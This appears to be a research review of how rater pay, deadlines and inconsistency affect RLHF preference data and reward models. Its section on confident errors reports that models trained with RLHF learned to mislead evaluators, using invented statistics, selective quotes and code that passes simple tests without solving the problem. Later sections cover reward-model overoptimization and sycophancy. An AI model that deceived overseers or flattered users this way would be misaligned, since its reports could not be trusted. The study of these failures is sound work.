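Mason and Watts (2009) found that on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, workers who earned more per task completed more tasks but did not do them any better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, meaning that the better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them. But workers put in more effort when Mason and Watts paid only for completed batches than when they paid for each task, according to *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013).

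Mao and colleagues compared three ways of paying people to search graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips caused by a passing planet. They paid some workers per graph, some per dip marked and some for their time. Total pay was about the same and never depended on accuracy, but the quality of the work and the time people spent on it differed significantly. Workers could abuse each scheme in a different way, so the researchers required at least five seconds on each graph, allowed no more than eight marks, and ended a session after three minutes of inactivity.

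*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports the most useful experiments for predicting when pay will matter. The researchers asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread articles containing 20 planted spelling errors. Everyone earned 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally outperformed the no-bonus group by the same amount, which contradicts Mason and Watts.

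Ho and colleagues suspected that people worked harder for the unconditional dollar because they feared losing it. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject work and pay nothing, and workers often don't know what standard they have to meet. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. In earlier studies where higher pay had no effect, the tasks were easy or the instructions may have made the standard clearer.

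This result suggests that unclear standards and the fear of losing pay can make people more careful, which is awkward for critics of the vendors. But a proofreader can satisfy an unknown checker only by finding more errors, while a preference rater can also try to guess the checker's taste, so the same fear might make raters conform more rather than judge better.

The size of the bonus also mattered in proofreading, where five cents had little effect and each extra dollar brought about 1.4 more corrections. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, a 2013 study by Yin, Chen and Sun, found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, but the smallest bonus in the study was already four times the base payment. When the bonus changed between two similar tasks, quality rose after an increase and fell after a cut. That might be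 relevant to Mercor's Musen workers, whom the company invited to do nearly identical work for $5 an hour less.

Ho and colleagues then tried other tasks. A bonus helped people find differences between pairs of pictures, but had little effect on people transcribing handwriting, perhaps because they already got 95% of the words right. It also didn't help people transcribe heavily accented speech. Their accuracy was only 75%, so they had room to improve, but apparently they couldn't do so by trying harder.

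The researchers call a task *effort-responsive* if more effort produces better work. In proofreading, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. Time spent had no significant relationship with quality in either transcription task.

Preference rating can resemble any of these tasks. Checking a long answer for false claims is like proofreading, so pay and time probably matter. When one answer is obviously bad, almost anyone will reject it at any wage. Someone who knows no astrophysics may be unable to choose between two answers about black holes, even for a large bonus. Higher pay might still help by attracting a physicist to do the rating, rather than by making the same rater try harder.

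Ho and colleagues suggest that, before offering bonuses, companies run a small trial with fixed pay and plot quality against time. A vendor could do this for factual comparisons but would struggle to measure quality when the better answer is a matter of taste. Paying people to match the majority works for finding spelling errors, because a word that several people flag is probably misspelled, but with preferences it rewards conformity.

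### Clear rules and an accuracy bonus

Guidelines may affect accuracy more than pay does. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) compared their effects in an experiment with 307 people. Each participant judged, for each of 100 photographs of building entrances, whether a wheelchair user could get in without meeting a barrier.

One group received only a vague standard, which required the entrance to be accessible to wheelchair users without another person's help. Another received detailed rules, including that a doorstep could be at most two centimeters high and that a ramp needed a handrail. A third received an incomplete version of these rules. Half the participants, spread across all three groups, could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

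| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% |
| Detailed rules and bonus | 86.7% |

After the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience, detailed rules raised accuracy by 13 percentage points over the vague standard, and the bonus raised it by 2. The bonus had a clear effect only among people with detailed rules. People had no time limit, and the bonus slowed them down from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds a photograph.

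The advantage of rules is partly built into the experiment. One of the researchers set the correct answers by applying the detailed rules, so the other groups had to meet criteria they had never seen. A participant with the vague standard who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail would be marked wrong, although some wheelchair users might manage it easily. The experiment therefore shows that people follow a company's definition more closely when they know what it is. That is useful if a developer wants raters to apply its judgment, but less so if it wants to learn the raters' own.

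It is also weaker evidence about pay than the paper's subtitle implies. The subtitle refers to "higher pay", but the researchers tested a bonus for accuracy rather than a higher wage. They describe the basic £4.50 both as an hourly rate and as payment for the whole study, which took less than five minutes on average. The bonus was therefore either two-thirds of basic pay or more than eight times basic pay, so the cost of those two extra points is hard to judge.

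### What a company can learn by checking

A bonus for accuracy requires a way to measure accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem for preference rating in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They use a principal-agent model, an economic model in which someone (the principal) hires someone else (the agent) but cannot see how hard they work. Here the principal is the company developing the language model and the agent is the rater.

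The rater chooses a level of care, η, which is the share of comparisons they judge properly, and picks at random on the rest. More care takes more effort from the rater and gives the company better data. The company sees the rater's answers but not η, and it cannot infer η from the finished model because training combines many people's ratings.

It can ask an expert to judge some of the same comparisons. The chance that the rater and the expert agree is then:

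P(agree) = (1 + c × η) / 2

The number c measures how strongly careful raters and experts tend to favor the same answer. Suppose that on every comparison, careful raters pick the more popular answer 70% of the time and experts pick it 90% of the time. Then c is 0.32. A rater who is always careful agrees with experts 66% of the time, and a rater who is careful on only 80% of comparisons agrees 62.8% of the time. To tell these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the company would need to check about 2,400 comparisons.

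Liu and colleagues estimated the minimum number of checks for four real datasets, assuming an ideal test with access to each answer's popularity. Three still required between 100 and 500 checks per rater. They point out that a company that can pay for that many expert judgments could hire the experts to do the rating.

One proposal is to show raters some comparisons twice and count how often they repeat their choices. If a careful rater repeats 95% of choices, a rater who is careful on only 80% of comparisons will repeat 86%, and about 110 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two apart. But if careful raters repeated only 68% of their choices, as participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, it would take about 1,900 repeated comparisons, and most of the method's advantage would disappear.

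Repeated comparisons also miss raters who take a consistent shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass perfectly without reading either one. The model leaves out such raters because it treats careless choices as coin tosses. That assumption also matters most for whether hurried errors cancel out.

Liu and colleagues compare two contracts for turning the results of the company's checks into pay. A binary contract pays a base salary, plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes the assessment. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks the rater passes. For each contract, Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is than if it could directly observe how carefully the rater works.

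With n checks, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a binary contract and 1/n under a linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut it to about 44% of its original size under the binary contract and 25% under the linear one. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. The loss arises because most people dislike risk. A careful rater can narrowly miss a fixed bonus through bad luck, so the company has to pay more to make up for that possibility. Raters who cared only about their average pay would not need this compensation.

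The model fixes the number of comparisons each rater completes. In the invented example, the only reason to hurry is to fit more tasks into an hour, so the model cannot show whether a bonus would overcome that temptation. It also assumes that a rater is equally careful on easy and hard comparisons. Liu and colleagues used real preference data in their calculations, but they did not offer these contracts to real raters.

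### Confident errors and short deadlines

Raters can miss errors even when they are paying attention. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked online workers to score chatbot answers for overall quality from 1 to 5 and a separate group to mark specific errors. The answers included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

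The researchers then told the chatbots to answer either confidently or cautiously. They checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the workers'. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was confident. Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more confident.

Carelessness alone cannot explain this. Hosking and colleagues tested workers' attention by including some answers to the wrong question, and workers rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. A vendor that tests raters only with obviously bad answers could therefore conclude that they are doing well even as they miss many factual errors.

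Hosking and colleagues varied the answers but not the workers' pay or time. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. The models differed in other ways, so this is only preliminary evidence that raters' bias toward assertive answers had affected a finished model.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set time limits in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which tested models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people could read carefully in that time. Programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

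After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their wrong answers much more often.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

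The models had become better at defending mistakes. Their answers included invented statistics and selective quotations, and had fewer contradictions. One incorrect program was so tangled that an evaluator could not follow it and relied on a few tests, all of which the program passed.

Evaluators judging the passages earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The evaluators still made mistakes despite the bonus and the extra effort.

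Wen and colleagues did not vary the deadline or train the models on the timed judgments, so these results don't prove that short deadlines teach models to deceive. The reward model in the first row of the table learned from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Even unhurried feedback can thus produce a model that misleads people, at least when the people who check its answers are in a hurry. It is unknown whether evaluators with an hour would have caught the errors.

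The programming result is closer to a test of how a shortcut affects training. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. They built this habit into the training signal by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests without solving the whole problem. No rater's choices went into that signal, but the result suggests that hurried raters could have the same effect if they all checked the same few things.

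### Response times and fatigue

Recent studies have looked at how long raters take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which people gather evidence for each option until they have enough to choose. In this model, people with a strong preference choose quickly, so a fast choice should carry more weight than a slow one. Using response times this way improved predictions of which images people preferred.

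Text may be different, because reading takes time whatever the reader thinks of it. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time was only a weak sign of how strongly raters preferred one answer to another. This may be because some fast raters do poor work, and the method wrongly counts their speed as strong preference. Raters may also skim long answers.

Paying raters by the task could make this confusion worse. A rater may choose in 20 seconds because one answer is terrible or because the next task pays $5, and the response time alone would not show which. The record would be more informative if it included how the rater was paid and how much time they were allowed. But *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that standard preference datasets do not yet include even response times, although these would be easy to record.

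The evidence on fatigue is more limited. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. They seem to have been labeling without paying close attention, but the study did not vary hours or pay, and it looked at sentiment labeling rather than preference rating.

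*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) studied people comparing model answers. It reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters made a simple choice between two answers, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 with a new format the paper proposes. But each format had only five raters, so one tired person could account for much of the difference. The experiment varied the format but not shift length or pay.

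### The experiment that is missing

To show that pay or time limits change a chatbot, a study would have to vary one of them, collect preference ratings under each condition and train models on those ratings. No known public study does all three.

| Study | Varied pay or time? | Preference rating? | Trained a model on the judgments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Watts | Pay | No | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Form of pay | No, finding planets | No |
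| Ho and colleagues | Pay | No, proofreading and other tasks | No |
| Laux and colleagues | Accuracy bonus | No, labeling photographs | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Only in theory | Yes | No |
| Hosking and colleagues | No | Yes, plus marking errors | No |
| Wen and colleagues | No, limits were fixed | No, judging correctness | No, used other feedback |
| *ResponseRank* | No, used recorded times | Yes | Yes, reward models |

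The pay experiments suggest that incentives probably affect how thoroughly raters check facts, because effort helps with that work. They provide much weaker evidence about whether a hurried rater becomes more tolerant of flattery or quicker to approve a refusal. The effect on fact-checking could also be small, like the effect of the accuracy bonus for photographs, or larger when the task is harder and the deadline is short.

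Researchers could test the effects of pay and time limits by randomly assigning raters to hourly pay or a piece rate, and to a limit of three or fifteen minutes, then having everyone compare the same answers. They would train several copies of one model on each group's ratings, because copies can differ by chance even when trained on identical data. A guaranteed minimum wage would make the experiment fairer to the raters, but it would also remove some of the pressure that workers describe in real rating jobs.

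Vendors could look for an effect of time limits on ratings without running an experiment. If GlobalLogic kept its records, it could check whether its raters began to favor longer or more confident answers after the cut in time limits that one of them described.

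## Do rating errors cancel out or become a learned bias?

A developer doesn't need every rating to be right, because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons and random errors tend to average out. If hurried raters make mostly random errors, their deadlines matter less than the industry's critics believe. But if their errors tend to favor the same kind of answer, collecting more ratings won't remove the bias.

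### Getting a signal from unreliable raters

Vendors can start by removing raters who aren't trying. Suppose a vendor hides 20 gold tasks, which have known answers, among a rater's comparisons and requires 16 correct. A rater who picks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, while one who gets 90% of such tasks right has about a 96% chance.

Having several raters judge the same comparison also helps. If each rater independently picks the better answer 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with five raters, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. OpenAI mostly had one contractor judge each comparison for InstructGPT, but a reward model can get a similar benefit from comparisons that resemble each other. If thousands of pairs contrast an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, a mistake on any single pair has little effect.

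Developers can also clean up the data afterwards. Liu and colleagues list several ways to do this, including removing suspicious labels and treating the rest as probably right rather than certainly right. They also report that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets and can make the finished model significantly worse. If half the raters pick at random, the preferred answer's lead shrinks by half, and the developer needs about four times as many ratings to measure it equally well.

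*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides good evidence that large datasets can overcome random error. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models on these choices, used them to pick the best of many new answers, and scored the picks with the large model. The picks improved with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data brought a slightly smaller gain than the last.

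Aouad and colleagues then added random error to the choices, which reversed 33.6% of them. The same trend continued with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect that noisy datasets must be larger for the errors to average out. Reversals were most likely when two answers had similar scores. Each reversal was independent of the others, so the experiment did not test what happens when many raters make the same mistake.

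Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that errors leave the ranking of answers intact under a certain condition. They treat an answer's value to a particular rater as its average value plus an unobserved deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same ordinary distribution (such as a bell curve) for every answer, a reward model with enough data ranks the answers by their average value. Tiredness that makes a rater equally unreliable about every answer meets this condition, but a habit of favoring long answers doesn't, because the deviation then depends on the answer.

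### When half the raters are in a hurry

In a hypothetical comparison, raters choose between a short, correct answer and a long one that contains a mistake. Careful raters choose the short answer only 60% of the time because some of them value the extra detail in the long one. The table shows what happens when half of these raters are replaced, either by people who click at random or by hurried people who choose the short answer 30% of the time. A positive score difference means the reward model scores the short answer higher.

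| Raters | Share choosing the short answer | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | +0.41 |
| Half careful, half clicking at random | 55% | +0.20 |
| Half careful, half hurried | 45% | −0.20 |

The random clickers weaken the preference for the short answer without reversing it. Even if they made up 90% of the group, the short answer would win 51% of the time. Hurried raters produce a tie once they make up a third of the group, and beyond that the long answer wins. With the β of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of the short answer by more than 20,000 if half the raters clicked at random, and divide them by the same factor if half were hurried.

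Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula for such mixtures in their argument about strained raters, and it works just as well for hurried ones:

p = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the probability that a rater chooses the answer under normal conditions, f is the fraction of ratings made under altered conditions, and δ is how much those conditions change the probability. For the hurried raters, δ is −0.30, so the result is 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.30, or 45%. For raters who click at random, δ is always 0.50 − p₀, or −0.10 here. Random clicking can therefore move a preference toward an even split but never past it, while a shared habit can reverse the preference, as hurrying does in this example.

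Close comparisons are the easiest to reverse. If careful raters chose the short answer 90% of the time and hurried raters chose it 30% of the time, more than two-thirds of the group would have to be hurried before the group preferred the other answer. If careful raters chose it only 52% of the time, about 9% would be enough. Liu and colleagues found that most comparisons were close in three of the four preference datasets they examined. Reversing one close comparison does little harm because the two answers were almost equally good. Reversals do damage when they all favor the same feature, such as length, and the reward model learns to favor it everywhere.

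The hurried raters don't have to influence each other for this to happen. Strangers who each skim for their own reasons produce the same shift. But when raters share an office, a schedule or a supervisor, their judgments may also be correlated, which makes a dataset less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

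N is the total number of raters, n is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48. The margin of error on an evenly split question would grow from about 3 percentage points to 14. The average shift would stay the same but would be harder for the developer to measure. These numbers are illustrations too, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. No experiment has established how much a short deadline changes preference ratings either, so δ is unknown for every real project.

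### What quality checks miss

A screening test measures how people rate when they are trying to get the job. Someone who reads every word of the test may start skimming once a deadline is set. Screening can also select raters who make the same errors. OpenAI favored contractors who ranked answers as its researchers did, so a candidate who shared the researchers' biases would have passed more easily.

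Gold tasks work best when the right answer is obvious, so raters can pass them and still miss factual errors in confident answers, as the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did. If the person who wrote the approved answers missed such errors too, gold tasks would penalize the raters who noticed them.

Agreement rates can rise as the ratings get worse. In the invented example, two careful raters agree 52% of the time, because careful raters split almost evenly between the two answers. Two hurried raters agree 58% of the time, because most hurried raters choose the long answer. A vendor that watched only the agreement rate would conclude that shorter deadlines had improved quality.

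Majority votes have the same weakness. If raters vote independently and each picks the better of two answers only 40% of the time, the majority vote of 25 raters is right about 15% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority vote more accurate only when each rater is right more than half the time.

Experts who work without a deadline can catch an error that raters share, but their overall rate of agreement with a rater may not reveal it. In the earlier calculation with Liu and colleagues' model, a fully careful rater agreed with experts 66% of the time, and one who guessed on a fifth of the comparisons agreed 62.8% of the time. A rater who never guessed, but who chose the popular answer 30% of the time instead of 70% on a tenth of the comparisons, would also agree with experts 62.8% of the time. The company would consider these last two raters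 equally good, although the first adds random error and the second may be teaching the model to prefer long answers.

It would be more useful to give some of the same comparisons to a second group with no deadline and see which kinds of answers each group prefers. Distinguishing a 45% win rate from a 60% one, with a 5% risk each of a false positive and a false negative, takes about 235 independent ratings from each group. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% takes about 6,000 from each, so a vendor could find a large bias with a few hundred ratings per group but might never notice a small one.

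### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some ratings may not reflect any preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same survey questions often changed almost at random from one interview to the next. He concluded that many respondents had no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters also give such answers, known as non-attitudes, and that developers have focused far more on combining ratings than on checking whether they mean anything.

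Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. A constructed preference carries some information about the rater's values but may change with the wording. Other ratings result from confusion about the task. To tell these apart from stable preferences, they propose checking whether a rater gives similar scores when an item comes back later, when its wording changes, when the answers appear in a different order, and when another item raises the same issue.

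They applied the first of these checks to the chatbot scores in PRISM and found 44 cases in which someone had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored an accurate explanation of whether people can bury a geocache at 89 one time and 15 another. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion and one as a real but unsettled view.

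The researchers looked only at scores that had changed a lot, so the 25 cases don't show that most ratings lack a real preference behind them. They also had to rely on their own judgment about whether anyone could have a real preference about a given answer. It is unclear how common such changes are. The main analysis found conflicting scores in 20% of similar pairs from PRISM, while an appendix reports about 55% for a much larger selection. The larger selection may include different answers to the same question, which people could reasonably score differently.

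The test of wording used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Participants judged the requests and not the chatbot's answers, so these are not preference ratings, but they allow a direct comparison of many people's judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart.

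In one of these pairs, the errors canceled out. Both requests were about finding weaknesses in an app, and although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. In another pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording had moved many people in the same direction, so more raters would not have closed the gap. Raters were about equally inconsistent in both pairs, so counting the inconsistent ones would not have shown which average to trust. However, one of the reactor requests asked for maximum power output, so some raters may have seen a real difference between the two.

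### Does filtering remove noise or people?

The details of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper support smaller effects from filtering out inconsistent raters than its headline figures do. Those figures are that filtering flipped 18.6% of majority harm verdicts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. However, the 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

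The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and used their majority vote as the verdict on whether the request was harmful. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to add the two together. Even so, a developer using small groups of raters would get a noticeably different standard of harm depending on which raters it kept, and the consistent raters were stricter.

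Filtering out the inconsistent raters should improve the standard if their scores were random, but the measure of inconsistency could also penalize careful judgment. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. PluriHarms includes mild and severe versions of similar requests by design. A rater who gives every self-harm request about 80 points therefore looks consistent, while one who gives a question about warning signs 10 points and a request for instructions 95 looks inconsistent. The second rater may be reading more closely. That rater would also give many requests low scores, which could help explain why raters who seemed inconsistent were more permissive (correlation −0.65).

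Li and colleagues give another reason to think that filtering removes some real opinions. They found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when the models accounted for the individual rater, which would not happen if disagreements were pure noise. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. These background traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and counting combinations of traits raised this to 7%.

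Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological measures barely predicted which raters would be inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore probably not exclude a particular demographic group, but it could still exclude people with a more permissive view of harm. Nobody has yet tested whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

Repeating identical items is a fairer test, because a careful rater has little reason to score the same answer differently. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend an "unsure" button and pay that doesn't penalize raters for taking time to think. The button would be particularly useful when vendors ask raters to judge subjects they know nothing about, provided the vendors don't punish them for using it.

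### One vote per comparison, whatever the stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that standard training combines raters' choices by ranking answers on their average chance of beating the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method in which candidates earn a point for each rival that a voter ranks below them.

The method doesn't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students who need it and makes the answer 1 point worse for everyone else. Including it would bring an average benefit of 1.2 points per student, but the answer would still lose 80% of the comparisons. The method also gives careful and hurried raters equal weight, so a vote against an answer because it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug counts the same as a vote for it because of its neat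 layout.

The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. Suppose 60% of raters are hurried and rank a polished but flawed answer first, a correct one second and a vague one third. The other 40% are careful and rank the correct answer first, the vague one second and the flawed one third. If raters compare only the flawed and correct answers, the flawed one wins 60% of the time. If they compare all three, the flawed answer wins an average of 60% of its comparisons and the correct one wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to the vague one. The reward model then ranks the correct answer first, even though most raters are hurried. A developer might therefore reduce the effect of a shared error by comparing a wider variety of answers, but it cannot rely on this without knowing what the error is.

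Mixing ratings from people who judge by different standards can make a reward model more likely to favor harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings favored the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, while one trained on both sets favored it in 25.1%.

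The method estimates a range of scores for each answer, so a developer can judge the answer by the bottom of its range. Doing so reduced the rate for one version of the method from 32.1% to 13.4% without making it worse at recognizing helpful answers. It worked because the two groups of raters disagreed, and they would not disagree over an error they shared.

### How training enlarges an error

A small error in a reward model can have a large effect because training searches for answers that score well, including answers that score well by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to judge which answers were better, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimized a language model for the smaller models' scores. At first,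 the large model's scores rose along with the smaller models' scores. Eventually the large model's scores fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

More data reduced the problem. The training labels always favored the answer that the large model scored higher, so they contained neither random error nor rater bias. The decline came from errors that the smaller reward models made in learning from these consistent labels. The experiment shows that optimization can exploit a reward model's errors, but it does not show that optimization enlarges the biases of human raters.

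Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of purely random error. If a reward model's scores equal the true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, half of any improvement in the score is a real improvement in quality. The other half is error, but optimizing the score never makes the answers worse on average. Quality did fall in the experiments, so random error of this kind cannot be the full explanation.

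Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in models trained directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and might have made it worse.

The effect of a rater bias depends on how tightly the developer limits the model's drift, which is set by the parameter β. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a shared bias raises support for a type of answer from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to its score. At the theoretical optimum, which real training doesn't reach, this increase multiplies the odds of that type of answer by about 3.3 if β is 0.1, and by about 400 if β is 0.02, a looser limit.

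### Learning to agree with the user

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of a bias that may pass from raters to models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) analyzed existing human preference data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the earlier paper's main finding was that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for the answer's truthfulness and other qualities.

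Shapira and colleagues worked out when training would increase this tendency. It depends mostly on whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake, and on how often the model already agrees before this training. Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing answers all score 0.12 higher than corrections. With β at 0.1, the optimal model agrees about 59% of the time. If the model is sure of its facts and starts out agreeing only 0.1% of the time, the same score difference raises the rate to just 0.3%.

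A few strong preferences can also outweigh many weak ones. Imagine ten pairs, each with one answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. In nine of the pairs, 55% of raters favor the agreeing answer. In the tenth, almost every rater recognizes the mistake, and only 5% favor the agreeing answer. On average, the reward model will score the corrections slightly higher, because a near-unanimous choice implies a much larger score difference than a narrow one.

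To test which tendency is stronger in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

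They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where reward models favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The same process can therefore strengthen a bias or correct it, depending on what the reward model has learned. A model that had gone through full RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

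This is good evidence that reward models can favor agreement and that optimization then increases it. It is weaker evidence about the raters, because the researchers did not trace the reward models' scores back to individual ratings. It also doesn't show that poor working conditions are to blame. A well-paid rater with plenty of time might prefer a supportive answer out of kindness, or might believe the same falsehood as the user.

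If shared beliefs are an important cause of sycophancy, people should be most likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that independent raters produce less sycophantic models. In 2025, OpenAI began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who rate answers to their own questions, as a reward signal. If the conjecture is right, replacing paid raters with users could make sycophancy worse, even though it would remove the vendors' deadlines.

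Developers can also subtract points from answers that endorse a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, though they did not train a model with it. The penalty requires software that reliably recognizes agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. Length is much easier to measure, but before penalizing it, a developer would have to find out how much of the raters' preference for long answers came from haste and how much from wanting detail.

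## Raters who use language models to do the work

Raters who ask the same chatbot which answer is better will share its mistakes, and hiring more of these raters won't correct them. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to measure how often paid online workers use a language model to do their tasks. Most of the figures come from writing tasks, so they are a poor guide to how many preference ratings come from a model.

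### Crowd workers and ChatGPT in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early test around June 1, 2023. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They expected this to take about four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 people.

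The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a model. They also had summaries of the same 16 abstracts from a 2019 study, written before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier to distinguish human writing, including 128 of the old summaries, from 320 summaries that they had ChatGPT write. The classifier was right 99% of the time in tests. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

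For each new summary, the classifier estimated the probability that a model had written it. This probability was above 50% for 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The published estimate of 33% to 46% comes from these two cutoffs and leaves out sampling error. The 95% confidence intervals for the two percentages together run from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also checked the classifier against recordings of workers' keystrokes. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier attributed all five to humans. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a fifth of human summaries would still get all five right about a third of the time. Pasting alone did not show that a worker had used a model, because many workers had pasted passages from the original abstract. But 13 of the summaries with pasted text had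 very little in common with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of those.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task in July 2023 on Prolific, a platform designed for research. They estimated the share of 168 workers who used a model in three ways, and the estimates ranged from 33% to 35%. They then randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine versions of the task. In some versions they asked workers not to use a model, in some they made the text harder to copy, and in some they did both. The table shows the estimated share of workers who used a model.

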